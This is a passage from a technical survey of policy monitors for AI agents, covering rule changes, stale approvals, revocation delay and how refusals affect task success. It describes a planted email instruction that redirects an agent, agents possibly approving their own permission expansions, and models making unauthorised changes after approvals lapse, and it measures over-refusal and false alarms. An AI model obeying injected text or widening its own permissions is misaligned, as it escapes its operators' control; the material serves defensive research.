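The researchers prove in Lean that three kinds of change always preserve existing work: raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, and swapping two neighbouring permissions that never cover the same action. The proof for quotas shows that no permission ever has fewer uses left under the new policy than under the old one. This is true at the start because the quotas have only gone up. If the old policy uses permission *j* for the next call, *j* also has a use left under the new policy, so the new policy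 uses either *j* or an earlier permission *k* that fits. If both policies use *j*, both counts fall by one and the comparison still holds. If the new policy uses *k*, then *k* must already have run out under the old policy, which would otherwise have used it. The new policy can't have fewer than zero uses of *k* left, and its count for *j* hasn't changed. The comparison therefore holds after every call, so the new policy never refuses a call that the old one allowed.

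For other changes to permissions with finite quotas, a program proposes a relation between the old and new counts, and Lean checks whether the relation still holds after every possible call. If the check fails, the question remains unresolved.

The researchers tested the method on 51 changes they had written themselves. A separate program explored all the workflows and found that 21 changes preserved every workflow and 30 lost at least one. The checks certified exactly those 21. They also certified a real change from Dyad, an open-source app builder that raised its quota of free messages from five to ten. The model doesn't match Dyad exactly, because it leaves out how Dyad gives back quota when a message fails and resets it over time.

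The retailer couldn't get a certificate for lowering its refund limit to $100 if one of the workflows it wants to preserve is a $140 refund. It may still lower the limit, but it would know in advance that some customers need another way to get a refund.

A rule change can preserve every existing workflow and still be unsafe. In one of the *Agenra* examples, an agent may send a report once. Raising that quota to two preserves every workflow but also permits a second send. A comparison that looks at single calls, as Progent's does, wouldn't catch this because each send was already allowed on its own. Progent's rules have no quotas, but anyone who adds quotas has to include them in the comparison.

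The proofs also assume one call at a time and compare what two policies allow from the start of a task. They don't cover a switch partway through, when the agent has already used some permissions. For now, this makes the method more useful for changing policies between tasks than during one.

### Policies written per task and policies fixed beforehand

One way to avoid changing the rules during a task is to write a new policy for each task. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, argue that nobody can write rules in advance for every situation a general-purpose agent will meet. For example, an agent may be right to delete an email when the user is clearing out junk, but not when the email is about work. In their system, Conseca, a model writes a policy when the user makes a request, and ordinary software enforces it throughout the task.

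The model receives the request, the tool documentation and any other information the developer chooses to trust, such as email addresses and file names. It never receives the text of emails, so instructions planted there can't change the policy. For example, if Alice asks the agent to reply to urgent work emails, the policy forbids deleting emails and allows sending them only from Alice, to addresses at `work.com`, with "urgent" in the subject. The model also writes a reason for each rule so a person can check it.

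Even the published example needs that check. Its stated reason is that the recipient must be one of the work contacts on the email list, but its pattern accepts any address that contains `@work.com`, such as `eve@work.com.example.net`.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 20 tasks involving files and email, running each task five times. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed none with a fixed policy that blocked all changes, because every task required writing something. They also planted an email with an instruction to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. The agent without a policy forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user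 had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

These results are promising but preliminary. The two fixed policies were extremes, and a fairer comparison would include one carefully written by an expert. Conseca also can't handle the Slack invitation well, since the details are in a message that the policy-writing model isn't allowed to read. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the design assumes the policy-writing model is safe. It also argues that an agent under an attacker's control could predict the policy and reach a harmful goal through steps that each look harmless, which Conseca would miss because it checks each action separately.

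Palumbo and colleagues take the opposite approach in FORGE, where people fix the rules before the agent starts. They assume these rules express what the user wants, and their guarantee excludes any policy that lets the agent modify it. People can review a fixed policy, test it and prove things about it before anything depends on it. Conseca generates its policies only seconds before they take effect, and few users will read one for every request.

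Fixed rules can still respond to what happens during a task, as the retailer's refund rule does when a supervisor approves a higher total for one order. *Agenra* lets a rule contain a blank, such as the recipient of a report, and specifies in advance which lookup may fill it. If a later lookup returns a different address, the blank can't be used for the rest of the task. If the staff directory is trustworthy, a similar rule could let the agent send the Slack invitation only to the person the directory lists as the new hire. Bob's message alone wouldn't be enough, because anyone who could tamper with it could fill the blank.

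Fixed rules should prohibit anything that must never happen. A model can then write narrower permissions for each task within those limits, so its mistakes do less harm. Tsai and Bagdasarian also expect developers to combine the two approaches.

### Who may install a rule

Progent supports this combination with fixed policies that rank above those written for a task. A company, a software developer and a user can each contribute one, in descending order of authority. If a higher policy explicitly forbids or allows a call, no lower policy can override it. If the higher policy has no rule for a call, the lower one decides, so the company has to explicitly forbid whatever it wants to rule out. Shi and colleagues' claim that adding a lower policy never allows more calls than the higher one does alone therefore doesn't follow from their algorithm.

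A ranking is only useful if the system separates the power to decide about one call from the power to change the rules for later calls. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that let plugins or remote services answer permission prompts. In several of them, including Claude Code, an answer could also change the operator's rules. The paper works out which changes a system can safely accept from a source it trusts only to answer prompts.

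If the system doesn't record who wrote each rule, it can accept only changes that keep every currently refused action refused. Suppose a plugin tries to remove a restriction it added. The stored policy would look the same if the operator had written that restriction, so a system that lets the plugin remove its own rule would also let it remove the operator's.

If the system does record who wrote each rule, each party can remove its own restrictions. The simplest safe check is to accept a deletion only if the rule's author requests it. Fei and colleagues prove that this check protects every party's restrictions when any one refusal is enough to block an action. A looser check can fail over several changes. It accepts a change if every action the change newly allows was, just before the change, refused only by the requesting party's own rules, but several such changes can together remove another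 party's restriction.

The check doesn't work for a list of permitted hosts, where adding an entry lifts a restriction for everyone. The system has to refuse such additions or take the list from a source that no answer can change. Claude Code has a set of rules that only an administrator controls, and Fei and colleagues recommend keeping important prohibitions there. They also recommend putting the check at the single step that all changes pass through, so it covers any new way of submitting a change.

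Records of who wrote a rule are reliable only if the system can reliably identify who is making a request. In *Agenra*, the agent can request tool calls but is not authorized to install rules or issue approvals. The prototype enforces this separation inside a single Python process, which offers no protection if the agent can run its own Python code there. The application also computes a digest of the interpreted request, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. The digest helps an auditor but doesn't authenticate anyone, because anybody can compute the digest of a policy they wrote.

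A digital signature would provide the missing evidence. The retailer's finance manager could sign each new policy with a secret key that the agent can't reach, and the monitor would reject any policy without a valid signature. The signature should also cover a version number and the agent's name. Otherwise someone could reinstall last Christmas's $500 limit, whose signature is still valid. Approvals need the same protection, because Progent can receive them through a programming interface, and an agent with access to it might be able to approve its own expansions.

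### Withdrawing a faulty change

The retailer can undo an accidental increase in the limit faster than an accidental cut. If someone raises the limit from $200 to $500 by mistake, changing it back is a narrowing and can apply immediately. Returning to $200 after a mistaken cut to $100 is an expansion, so it needs approval. The approval step inconveniences waiting customers, but without it an attacker could disguise an expansion as a correction.

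A change that cuts the limit to $100 and adds a bank account is harder to undo, because restoring the old rule means raising the limit, which is an expansion. The retailer should first remove the bank account, which is urgent and is a narrowing, and then seek approval for the higher limit.

Restoring a saved copy of the whole policy can also remove good rules, such as one the legal team added after the faulty change. Authorship records help here too. Fei and colleagues prove that, if the system has used their check throughout, deleting all of one party's rules leaves everyone else's refusals intact. Without such records, any procedure that removes a plugin's rules may also remove an identical rule that the operator wrote. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, tags each extension's rules with the extension's name and deletes exactly those rules when the extension stops. The retailer could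 similarly tag each rule with the change that introduced it, but it would also need to keep the text of any rule that a change deleted.

Withdrawing a rule doesn't reverse what the agent did under it. Refunds paid under the mistaken $500 limit stay paid, and the agent may still have the old limit in its context and offer it to the next customer. A refund that the monitor approved just before the withdrawal may not have reached the payment service yet.

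## Keeping pending actions in line with the current rules

Suppose the retailer cuts its refund limit from $200 to $100 just after the monitor has allowed a $140 refund:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The monitor checks the $140 refund against the $200 limit and allows it |
| 10:00:01 | The finance manager cuts the limit to $100 |
| 10:00:02 | The payment service pays out $140 |

The monitor decided correctly, but the refund broke the limit that was in force when the money moved. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, uses the term stale authorisation for acting on a permission after the rules or facts behind it have changed. The gap here is two seconds, but a refund can sit in a queue for an hour or wait all weekend for a supervisor.

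### What can change in between

A check that catches one kind of change can miss another:

| What changes | Example | A check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | The limit drops from $200 to $100 | Whether the order is still the same |
| An approval | The supervisor withdraws permission for a $300 refund | Whether the order and the limit are still the same |
| The target | Someone replaces the bank account on the order after the supervisor has approved the refund | Whether the approval is still valid |
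| A shared budget | Another agent spends the last of the day's refund money | Whether the policy, the approval and the order are still the same |

Some of these changes have caused security flaws in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews 17 fixed flaws in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval remained usable after something it depended on had changed. OpenClaw, for example, would run an approved script after someone had rewritten it, and a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the product executed.

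Agent frameworks can have the same gap. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval middleware and the OpenHands SDK both execute an approved call without rereading the approval or the outside state.

### A budget that two agents share

In Peng's example, a team has a daily limit of 10 credits and has already spent 9. Two of its agents each want to transfer 1 credit, agent A from Alice's account and agent B from Bob's:

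| Step | Event | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The monitor checks A's transfer: 9 + 1 ≤ 10, allow | 9 |
| 2 | The monitor checks B's transfer: 9 + 1 ≤ 10, allow | 9 |
| 3 | A's transfer takes effect | 10 |
| 4 | B's transfer takes effect | 11 |

Either transfer would have been fine alone. A database's usual protection against simultaneous changes may not help, because the transfers change different accounts and conflict only in their combined effect on the team's total.

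An atomic check prevents the overspend by making the check and the transfer one indivisible step. B's check can then start only after A's transfer. The total is 10 by then, so the monitor blocks B's transfer, since 10 + 1 exceeds the limit.

A reservation also works when the transfer comes much later. On allowing A's transfer, the monitor sets 1 credit aside. It allows a transfer only if:

spent + reserved + amount ≤ 10

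For B the sum is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so the monitor refuses immediately. When A's transfer takes effect, its credit moves from reserved to spent, so the sum stays the same. If someone cancels the transfer, the sum falls. The team therefore never spends more than 10 credits, as long as the monitor makes each reservation in one indivisible step.

AWS's budget rule works like a crude reservation because it counts requests, so a failed refund still uses up part of the limit until the 24-hour window passes.

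Peng tested a prototype with 256 competing transfers and a budget for 50. When nothing connected the check to the transfer, about 80 went through on average. The result was much the same when Cedar evaluated the rule, because it applied the rule correctly but to an outdated total supplied with each request. With atomic checks or reservations, exactly 50 went through. A single lock on all transfers was equally safe but made unrelated teams wait for each other. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds, the prototype completed 86 a second with a separate lock for each budget and 53 with a single lock.

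The choice between the two remedies matters more when a person has to approve the transfer. In another of Peng's tests, one transfer waited a second for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one transfer competing for the same budget were attempted. When the monitor checked again after the approval, the competing transfer had already used the money, so the monitor blocked the approved one. With a reservation, the monitor blocked the competing transfer instead. All 16 unrelated transfers went ahead in both cases. Both remedies respect the budget, but a reservation keeps the money available for the transfer awaiting approval, which ties up money for a request that the supervisor may reject.

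These mechanisms protect only the facts they control. Peng also ran Microsoft's toolkit in a scripted purchasing workflow without a language model. The toolkit's cost guard checks and charges an agent's daily budget in one step, and that limit was never exceeded. But the workflow checked the team budget and the stock before a delay, and about 13 of 72 completed purchases were no longer valid when they took effect. Peng's own guarantee requires every change to the budget to pass through the same mechanism, so a staff member who edits the total directly in the database can still cause an overspend.

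### Remedies for other changes

The monitor can set aside part of a budget, but it can't do that with a policy or an approval, so changes to these need different remedies.

The simplest method is to give each permission an expiry time. If permission for a refund lasts five seconds, a refund that has waited in a queue for an hour won't go through. This requires reliable clocks and a payment service that rejects expired permissions, but no contact with whoever changed the rule. The $140 refund in the first timeline would still go through, because only two seconds passed.

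A version number would stop a payment that was approved under old rules. The monitor stamps each permission with the version of the rules it used, and the payment service compares this with the current version as it pays. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading order that is authorised under version 41. While the order waits in a queue, the agent's trading limit falls and version 42 takes effect. The enforcement point rejects the order, which then needs a new authorisation.

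New evidence, such as a market disruption outside the conditions in which the agent was tested, lowered the allowed limit in this example even though nobody edited the policy. A version number that tracked only the policy text would not have changed. Shajari tested the approach only in simulated trading and notes that its strength depends on how the service carries out the action. If the service compares versions and places the order in separate steps, the version can change between them.

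A version number that covers too much causes unnecessary refusals. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, sixteen workers each had permission to change the same record at its current version. The first change raised the version number, and the service refused the other fifteen. An agent can also cause these refusals with its own changes. In another test, two changes to a ticket had approval at version 7. All five models sent both at once, and the first made the second stale.

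Santos-Grueiro proposes checking everything at the moment of the write, which he calls commit-time authorisation. The service must find one approval that is still valid, covers exactly this action and depends only on facts that are still true. Checking these conditions separately isn't enough. Suppose a supervisor approves a $300 refund to a customer's card. The customer then asks for a bank transfer instead. The supervisor approves that too, but later withdraws the second approval. A system that checks each condition separately could find that a valid approval exists (the first) and that an approval names the bank account (the second), and then pay into the account, although no valid approval covers that payment.

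If one database holds both the approvals and the records that the agent changes, it can do the whole check and the write in a single transaction. The retailer can't do this because its own system holds the approvals and the payment service moves the money. Rereading the approval just before paying leaves less time for it to change between the check and the payment, but it could still change.

The approval system can authorize the payment service to pay a refund by issuing a single-use grant. It first confirms that the approval still stands. The grant covers one exact refund and has an expiry time and a unique number. The payment service marks the number as used in the same step in which it pays, so nobody can use the grant twice.

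Santos-Grueiro compared several methods using separate approval and ticket services. Agents prepared a change to a ticket, and the experiment then withdrew the approval while the ticket stayed the same:

| Method | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Compare only the ticket's version during the write | Change goes through | Change goes through |
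| Reread both services, then write | Refused | Change goes through |
| Check, then obtain a single-use grant and use it up during the write | Refused | Refused |

Each combination gave the same outcome in all 15 runs, because the timing and the method determined it. In these runs, the withdrawal always came before the approval service issued the grant. A grant already issued remains usable until it expires. If it lasts τ seconds and each service's clock may be wrong by up to ε seconds, the action can take effect up to τ + 2ε seconds after the service issues the grant. For a ten-second grant and clocks accurate to half a second, that is 11 seconds. Immediate withdrawal would require a way to cancel issued grants. Very short grants also cause failures. When sixteen workers shared one client program, almost no 100-millisecond grant reached the service in time.

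Santos-Grueiro's Lean proofs cover withdrawn approvals and changed facts but assume a fixed policy, so they don't cover a cut in the retailer's limit. The grant can include the policy version, but the payment service must then be able to check which version is current.

Telling the agent about a change helps, but it can't replace the check. In another of Santos-Grueiro's studies, the agents' instructions permitted changes only while the approval and the conditions behind it held. An approval or another necessary fact then changed partway through 36 runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 runs without notice, and in 1 when a tool result included notice of what had happened. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the number fell only from 26 to 15. In 12 of those 15 runs, the model had sent the change before a notice could arrive.

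### Revocation delay and the agent's speed

The delay matters more when one permission covers many actions, as a login token does. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives a formula for the number of actions that can follow a revocation:

*V* = *v* × TTL

Here *v* is the number of actions per unit of time, and TTL ("time to live") is how long the permission lasts. With a 60-second permission, a person making one request a second can make at most 60 requests after the revocation, and an agent making 10,000 a second can make at most 600,000. These maximums apply when the revocation comes just after the permission begins. If it comes at a random moment, the average is half as many. For the retailer, agents that together issue 20 refunds a minute under five-minute permissions could issue up to 100 refunds under the old limit.

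Parakhin simulated a sales agent making 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and compared four ways to limit the damage:

| Method | Most actions possible after revocation | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Permission expires after 60 ticks | *v* × TTL | 6,000 |
| Agent checks for revocation every 23 ticks | *v* × (network delay + check interval) | 2,400 |
| Authority sends out the revocation immediately | *v* × network delay | 500 |
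| Agent must renew its permission after *n* = 50 actions | *n* | 50 |

Because the agent's speed was constant, these results mostly reproduce the formulas rather than test them. The figure of 2,400 matches its formula only if the network delay is one tick, but the scenario sets it at five.

Of these bounds, only the action limit doesn't depend on the agent's speed. A faster agent uses up its 50 actions sooner and must then ask again, at which point the authority refuses. But a slow agent could keep its permission for weeks, so it makes sense to add a time limit. The bound is then the smaller of *n* and *v* × TTL. In a banking simulation with slower agents, the action limit did no better than the time limit, allowing an average of 32.3 unauthorised actions compared with 29.9. The action limit also applies to each permission separately, so ten agents with 50 actions each could take 500 between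 them.

Renewing after every 50 actions adds a check to 2% of them, and renewing after every 10 adds one to 10%. The retailer can check every refund, since there are only a few a minute and each one moves money. Longer permissions suit frequent, harmless actions better, such as reading the price list. None of the formulas measures harm, and an attacker could use all 50 actions on the most damaging calls available.

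### Refusing an old plan and making a new one

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested what happens when a policy changes from deny to allow, or from allow to deny, while agents are working. They used teams of two, four or eight language-model agents that pass information along and propose an action. They ran each method on 240 cases, and in 120 of them the current policy allowed an action that the task required.

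| Method | Actions that broke the current policy | Required actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Use the cached policy | 120 of 240 cases | 0 of 120 |
| Reread the policy before proposing | 1 of 240 cases | 120 of 120 |
| Reread, then check the proposal's version and sources | 0 of 240 cases | 83 of 120 |

The 120 wrong actions don't measure how often outdated policies cause harm in practice, because the experiment reversed the policy in every case. The teams with the cached policy apparently got every case wrong, acting in the 120 where the action was now forbidden and failing to act in the 120 where it was now allowed.

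Rereading the policy fixed all but one error. The version check removed that error but blocked 37 required actions that the current policy allowed. The check also required a correct record of the information behind each proposal, and only 170 of the 240 proposals passed. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary software kept complete records of this kind in all 480 test cases. Having software attach the version and sources might therefore avoid many of the unnecessary refusals, but the policy-change experiment didn't test this.

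In a separate set of 240 cases, the team submitted outdated proposals to the version check. No wrong actions went through, but none of the 120 required actions did either. When the agents received an error message and one more try, none of their new proposals met all the requirements. Agents that started from the current policy completed all 120 required actions.

A version check can reject an outdated proposal but can't write a new one. If the retailer cuts its limit to $100, the check stops the $140 refund, and the customer still has a broken kettle. The agent could offer a replacement or ask a supervisor for an exception. The right choice depends on the conversation and the current rules, so the agent has to plan again.

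### Work that began under an earlier version

A refund takes seconds, but a complaint can stay open for weeks while the rules change several times. The safest default is to require every action to satisfy the rules in force when it takes effect, no matter when the task began. Otherwise, an agent with a hundred open complaints could keep applying the $200 limit long after the retailer had lowered it.

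This default can be unfair to people who relied on the old rules, such as a customer who has already sent back a kettle because the agent promised $140. The retailer could write an exception into the new policy that keeps earlier promises payable for 30 days, but it would need a record of those promises that the agent can't backdate. If the retailer cut the limit because of fraud, it might want a supervisor to review each promise instead, or allow no exceptions. Whoever changes the rule should decide how to treat these promises and any money the monitor has already reserved, because the monitor can't determine why the limit fell.

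Changing a rule also affects what anyone can claim about it. Suppose an order already has $150 in refunds when the limit on its total refunds drops to $100. The claim "No order's refunds ever exceed $100" is now false, and a proof by induction fails at its base case. The retailer can still prove that no refund after the change takes an order's total above $100.

A new rule that depends on an agent's earlier steps may need records that nobody kept. If the retailer forbids agents to email outsiders after reading a customer's file, the monitor needs a record of what each running agent read before the rule existed. Without that record, the monitor should treat the agent as having read such a file, or the retailer should restart the agent with an empty context.

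Some effects can't be undone. The retailer can ask a customer to return money, but it can't unsend an email. Parakhin points out that revoking a credential doesn't remove what an agent has already learned, so an agent that has read 50 records still has them in its context. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) asks what should happen to results that agents have already derived from data when they lose access to that data partway through a task. Labels that follow the data, like those in *Tether*, could help the retailer find drafts and files that contain it, but not copies that have already left the company.

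Stopping between linked steps can also do harm. If a new rule blocks a replacement after the agent has cancelled the original order, the customer gets neither. The agent should obtain the approvals and reservations for all the linked steps before it takes the first irreversible one.

Sometimes the retailer won't know whether an action took effect, for example when the connection to the payment service fails during a refund. Peng suggests recording the intended action under a unique identifier before calling the service, and keeping the money reserved until the outcome is clear. If the service recognises the identifier, the retailer can repeat the request without paying twice. Peng leaves designing and testing such a procedure to future work.

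## Handling refused actions and measuring the cost

The agent has refunded one $150 coffee machine and now requests a refund for a second one on the same order. That would bring the total to $300, so the monitor stops the request. The customer is still waiting for an answer, and the retailer has to decide what the agent should do next.

### Six possible responses

| Response | When it is suitable | What the agent does next |
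|---|---|---|
| Refuse without a reason | The reason would reveal something confidential | Guesses at another approach or gives up |
| Refuse with an explanation | A permitted way to do the task probably exists | Corrects the problem and tries again, or tells the customer why it can't |
| Alter the action | Only one correction makes sense, such as adding a missing credential | Continues from the altered action, which the result must describe |
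| Ask a person | The action is hard to undo and the rules can't settle whether it is justified | Waits, or works on something else |
| Roll back | The company controls everything the action changed, such as files in a sandbox | Continues from the restored state |
| Stop the run | The agent keeps repeating refused actions or seems to be under an attacker's control | Nothing, and a person takes over |

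The best default is usually to explain the refusal and name the missing step. For the coffee machine, the explanation could be "Refunds on this order would total $300 and the limit is $200. Ask a supervisor to approve a higher total." In Palumbo and colleagues' drug-research trials, the refusal included an instruction to get approval before querying the database. The agents did so in all 15 trials, and their final answers were all correct, as they were without the monitor.

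A refusal can also improve the work. In a demonstration with the coding assistant Copilot Chat, FORGE blocked the agent from publishing its code because no security scan had covered the latest edits. The agent ran the scan, which found that an attacker could insert database commands through a search box. The agent then rewrote the code, which passed the scan, and published it.

Altering an action is riskier. If the monitor cuts a $260 refund to $200 without reporting it, the agent will tell the customer to expect $260. For text, it is often better to have the model make the change. When FORGE rejected the draft that mentioned Alex's doctor's appointments, the model revised it using the rejected draft and the reason for the refusal. The model no longer had access to the private messages, so it could remove details but not reveal new ones.

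Repeated refusals need a limit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for auto mode, the judge in Claude Code. The agent receives the reason for each refusal and an instruction to look for a safer path instead of a way around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

An action that breaks a rule must stay blocked even after the agent reaches its retry limit. The system in *Think Before You Act* (2026) returns a suspicious change to the agent for up to two revisions and then carries out the next proposal without checking it. This prevents endless loops, but an agent that persists can still break the rule. That may be acceptable if the rule is advice about quality, but not if it caps refunds.

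### Refusals that saved the task

Refusing an action can increase the number of tasks an agent completes when that action would have ruined the task.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied agents on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The cancellation tool accepts any existing reservation, even one the airline's rules don't allow the agent to cancel. The agent then gets no error and may report success. In 78% of the failures with GPT-4o mini, the database ended up wrong without any tool returning an error.

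The team placed four small programs, called gates, in front of the tools that change data. A gate compares the proposed call with the database, then either allows it or refuses it and returns a reason. Over 50 tasks with five trials each, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new trials per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team didn't repeat that test.

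The gain came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused an action. On those, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Because the gate checks the booking record instead of relying on the customer's account, agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 trials. No setup without the gates succeeded more than once in 16.

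Palumbo and colleagues found a similar pattern with FORGE on the same benchmark. They ran each of three models four times on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, which makes 600 airline and 1,368 retail trials with the monitor and as many without:

| Agent | Airline, without → with FORGE | Retail, without → with FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% → 86.0% | 88.4% → 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% → 77.5% | 82.9% → 86.0% |
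| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% → 81.0% | 87.5% → 87.3% |
| Average | 74.7% → 81.5% | 86.3% → 87.4% |

Gemini's small decline came from the 48 airline tasks in which FORGE's monitor blocked nothing, so refusals probably didn't cause it. In the other two tasks, where FORGE refused at least one action, Gemini's success rate rose from 12.5% to 37.5%. Across all three models, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7% on airline tasks with a refusal and stayed at 84.8% on the rest.

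Agents still completed the task in 52 of the 68 airline trials and 108 of the 131 retail trials that included a refusal.

The retail gain is small, probably because the retail tools already reject many forbidden calls. Reddy and colleagues tested gates on eight retail tasks for this reason and found no benefit, as 40 of 64 trials succeeded without the gates and 37 with them. Much of the difference came from a bug in one gate that blocked corrected retries. If a retailer's payment service already enforces the refund limit, a second check is unlikely to improve the agent's success rate.

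"Success" in these results does not necessarily mean that the customer was satisfied. The benchmark mainly compares the final database with what the company's policy permits, so when a customer asks for a forbidden cancellation, the right outcome is no cancellation. It also misses violations that leave no trace in the database. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before the customer had logged in, and 13 of those trials still received full marks. The clear gains in both studies come from the same 50 airline tasks.

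Gates also need individual checks. Reddy and colleagues compared refusals with the benchmark's reference solutions. All 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were correct, but only 2 of 42 by the baggage gate were. Removing any one of the five candidate gates they had at that stage, except the cancellation gate, raised the success rate. Some agents also failed to recover after a refusal. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five trials.

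It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from blocking the action and how much from the explanation. *Think Before You Act* tested a related question by sending back every change to the database once, whether or not it was wrong. With GPT-4.1, success on the airline tasks stayed at 50.0%, compared with 72.0% for real checks. But in a separate comparison with gpt-oss-120b, a second look at every change helped as much as real checks. For some agents, most of the benefit may come from being asked to reconsider.

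The same system also blocks an agent from giving up early. When the agent tries to transfer a customer, the monitor can point out troubleshooting steps it skipped, but can't make it finish the work. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, all eight models improved, and the share of tasks they solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. The gain disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may depend heavily on how customers respond.

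### Refusals that cost the task

AgentDojo shows the opposite effect. Palumbo and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent on its 97 ordinary tasks five times, as well as on the attacked versions. In all four setups below, a program repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Additional defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
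| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Filter that selects the tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The two FORGE policies stop nearly the same share of attacks, but the information-flow policy interferes far more with legitimate tasks because it treats the agent's whole context as either trusted or untrusted. Once the agent has read anything untrusted, the policy refuses every consequential action. For example, if a user asks an agent to read a supplier's message and email a summary to Maria, the monitor refuses the email because the message made the context untrusted, even though the user supplied Maria's address.

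The provenance policy checks where each part of the action came from. Maria's address came from the user, so the email can go out, but an address from the supplier's message would be refused. The user must also have asked for that kind of effect, such as a deletion. If the user asks to delete "the largest file", the monitor uses the file listing to identify that file and refuses to delete any other.

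The provenance policy still lost 21 percentage points on ordinary tasks. Some legitimate values appear only in untrusted text, such as the account number on a bill that the user wants paid. An attacker's account number could come from the same place, so a rule based only on origin has to treat both the same way.

The monitor refused something in 151 of the 485 ordinary runs with this policy, and the agent completed only 36 of those. The other 115 runs are enough to explain the whole loss of about 103 completed tasks. In the airline trials, agents recovered from about three refusals in four, probably because the refusal usually pointed to a missing step or a wrong argument. On AgentDojo, the refused action was often the one the user wanted, and no permitted alternative existed.

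Moving from the tool filter to the provenance policy prevents about 2 more successful attacks per 100 attempts, but the agent completes about 11 fewer ordinary tasks per 100. That may be worthwhile for an agent that transfers money, but it would not be for one that drafts calendar entries. The retailer could apply the provenance policy only to refunds and outgoing email.

### The cost of a check and the cost of a refusal

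The mean time and model cost per trial in these experiments were:

| Test | Time without → with FORGE | Cost without → with FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 67.1 → 70.7 seconds | $0.257 → $0.266 |
| Retail | 63.8 → 63.6 seconds | $0.256 → $0.261 |
| Drug research | 59.4 → 67.3 seconds | $0.059 → $0.071 |
| AgentDojo, provenance policy | 5.9 → 7.7 seconds | Not recorded |
| AgentDojo, information-flow policy | 5.9 → 10.2 seconds | Not recorded |

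The check itself accounts for very little of this. With 32 airline agents running at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured in the agent's program. A hundred checks would add less than a tenth of a second.

A refusal adds more time and expense than a check because the model has to read the message, take the missing step and try again. The drug-research agents received 40 refusals in 15 trials, or about 2.7 per trial, and each trial took 7.9 seconds longer. If refusals caused all of the increase, each one added about half a cent and three seconds, roughly 4,000 times as long as a check takes. The simplest way to avoid refusals is to put the rule in the prompt as well, so that the agent asks for approval before its first attempt.

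The mean running time doesn't show how evenly delays are spread across runs. On AgentDojo, the provenance policy raised the mean by 30% but the median by only about 6%, so a minority of runs became much slower.

Using a model to judge actions adds cost. *Think Before You Act* estimates $0.013 to $0.023 per airline task for commercial language models in this role. A smaller model that only assigns probabilities to fixed answers cost at most $0.0017 and led to similar success rates.

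### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches every harmful run but also raises an alarm on 5% of harmless ones. This is close to *Tether*'s false-positive rate on software-engineering tasks. A million runs then contain:

- 100 harmful runs, all of which raise an alarm
- 999,900 harmless runs, of which 49,995 raise an alarm

Only 100 of the 50,095 alarms are real, or about 1 in 500. In general, if *p* is the share of harmful runs, *r* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

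share of alarms that are real = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If the retailer's agent handles 1,000 conversations a day, its staff will see 50 false alarms a day and about one real alarm every ten days. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, only about 1 alarm in 41 would be real. The rate would have to fall to 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real.

The refusal rate per run can be much higher than the rate per action. In Anthropic's test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. If errors were independent, a run with 100 such calls would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. At one company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a refusal, correct or not.

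Reducing false alarms can also let more harm through. Auto mode's fast first filter blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. The same model then reasoned at more length about the calls the filter had flagged, which cut that rate to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

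An alarm is much more likely to be real when agents break the rule often. If one run in ten breaks a rule and the false-positive rate is 5%, then 1,000 runs produce 100 real alarms and 45 false ones. Agents may break a rule against ineligible cancellations that often, but they almost certainly steal customer data less often.

### What people do with approval requests

A false alarm that goes back to the agent usually causes just one retry. If it goes to a supervisor, it also makes the supervisor less likely to read the next alarm carefully, an effect security researchers call approval fatigue.

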